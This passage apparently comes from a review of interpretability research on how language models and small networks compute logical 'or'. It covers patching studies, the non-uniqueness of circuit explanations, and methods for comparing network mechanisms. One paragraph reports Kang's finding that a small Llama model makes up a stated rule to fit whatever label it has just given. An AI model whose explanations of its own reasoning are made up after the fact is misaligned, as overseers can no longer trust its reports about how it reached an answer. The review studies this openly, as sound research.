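A model could therefore fail the battery's order item because it copies patterns, even if its "or" treats both parts alike. The evidence for the induction heads is less direct than the patching result, since the researchers measured where the heads attended but did not disable them. The task also requires the model to predict the next word, not to judge whether a sentence is true.

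Boguraev and colleagues started from a theory by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, on which "p or q" also means that p and q are each possible. This "or" is not a truth function. The inference from p to "p or q" (addition) is invalid for it, because p can be true while q is impossible. As with the classical operator, the order of p and q doesn't matter. They leave open whether language models represent anything like this "or".

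### Does a stated rule come from the same place as the labels?

Loo and colleagues took the agreement between GPT-4's stated rules and its labels as evidence that both come from one representation. Kang's thesis, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), tested this idea by patching a small Llama 3.1 model. The model learned rules such as "blue or a circle" from examples, labelled a new object, and then stated its rule. If one representation produces both the label and the stated rule, patching it should change the stated rule whenever it changes the label.

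Kang found patches that flipped the model's label but never changed the rule it stated. In other tests, swapping the test object changed the stated rule about 80% of the time, although the new object gave the model no new information about the right rule. When Kang replaced the model's label with the opposite one before the model stated a rule, the rule changed about 90% of the time. The model seems to have made up a rule to fit the label it had just given.

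The patching result is the weakest of these. For "not a circle", the patches that worked were in early layers, at the words describing the test object, so they may have changed how the model represented the object rather than the rule it applied. Kang ran the patching test only once for each rule, and the model was too small to do both tasks reliably. The results provide little evidence about GPT-4, which stated its rule before labelling.

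Kang also planned to test whether a model computes exclusive "or" in one step or builds it from "and", "or" and "not", but the thesis gives no result. The plan was to write both versions as small algorithms and see which better matched the model's internal states.

### More than one explanation can fit

Such a comparison might not give a clear winner. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, with two inner layers of three units each, to compute exclusive "or" and then searched it exhaustively for explanations.

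They first looked for circuits by removing every possible combination of parts and checking whether the rest still computed exclusive "or". Of these, 85 circuits did so perfectly. For each one, they counted the ways to read its units as logic gates consistent with the units' activity. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, for a total of 45,543.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm with intermediate results such as "p or q". They matched each result to a group of units, replaced that group's values with those from another input, and checked whether the network's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. There were 159 ways in total to match the two algorithms to the network.

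The problem grew with the size of the network. When the inner layers went from two units each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates.

These counts treat two explanations as different even if they only put the same algorithm in different places, and many of the others may differ only in a single gate. Under all of them, the network computes exclusive "or", so the results do not affect claims about which truth function a network computes on tested inputs. However, they weaken the claim that it does so by combining an "or" with an "and", since another reading of the same units may fit equally well.

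Méloux and colleagues accept that predicting or controlling a network may not require a unique explanation. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough to find out which operators the network contains. Their networks were tiny, and a language model has to use the same parts for a vast number of tasks. This might rule out many explanations, but they reply that someone would have to show that it does. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

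Labelled features can also be unstable when a sentence is reworded. To make a model easier to read, researchers often train a second network to imitate part of it with fewer active units, then label those units by hand or automatically. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active units before and after. In the least stable layer of GPT-2, an old and small model, only eight or nine of the 20 stayed the same with one type of imitation network, and 16 or 17 with another. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since its predicted next word changed for 21% of these replacements. A unit labelled "or" should at least stay active when the sentence is reworded, and patching the original model should confirm the unit's effect.

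In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work in the same way without describing how they work, which avoids choosing between written explanations. They create a family of variants of each network by changing parts that do not matter for the task, then measure whether internal states are as similar between the two families as within one. A score of 1 means that the families are indistinguishable by this measure.

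They checked the method on six hand-built solutions for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four solutions sorted the list and two counted its items. The sorting solutions had an average score of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting solutions, although all the networks were at least 96% accurate.

The same approach could help with "or". A researcher could build one network that adds p and q and applies a threshold, one that recognises each true row separately, and one that copies the label of the most similar stored case. The researcher could then see which of them a trained network resembles, but would first need to find out which parts of the trained network matter for "or", because the method depends on changing only the others.
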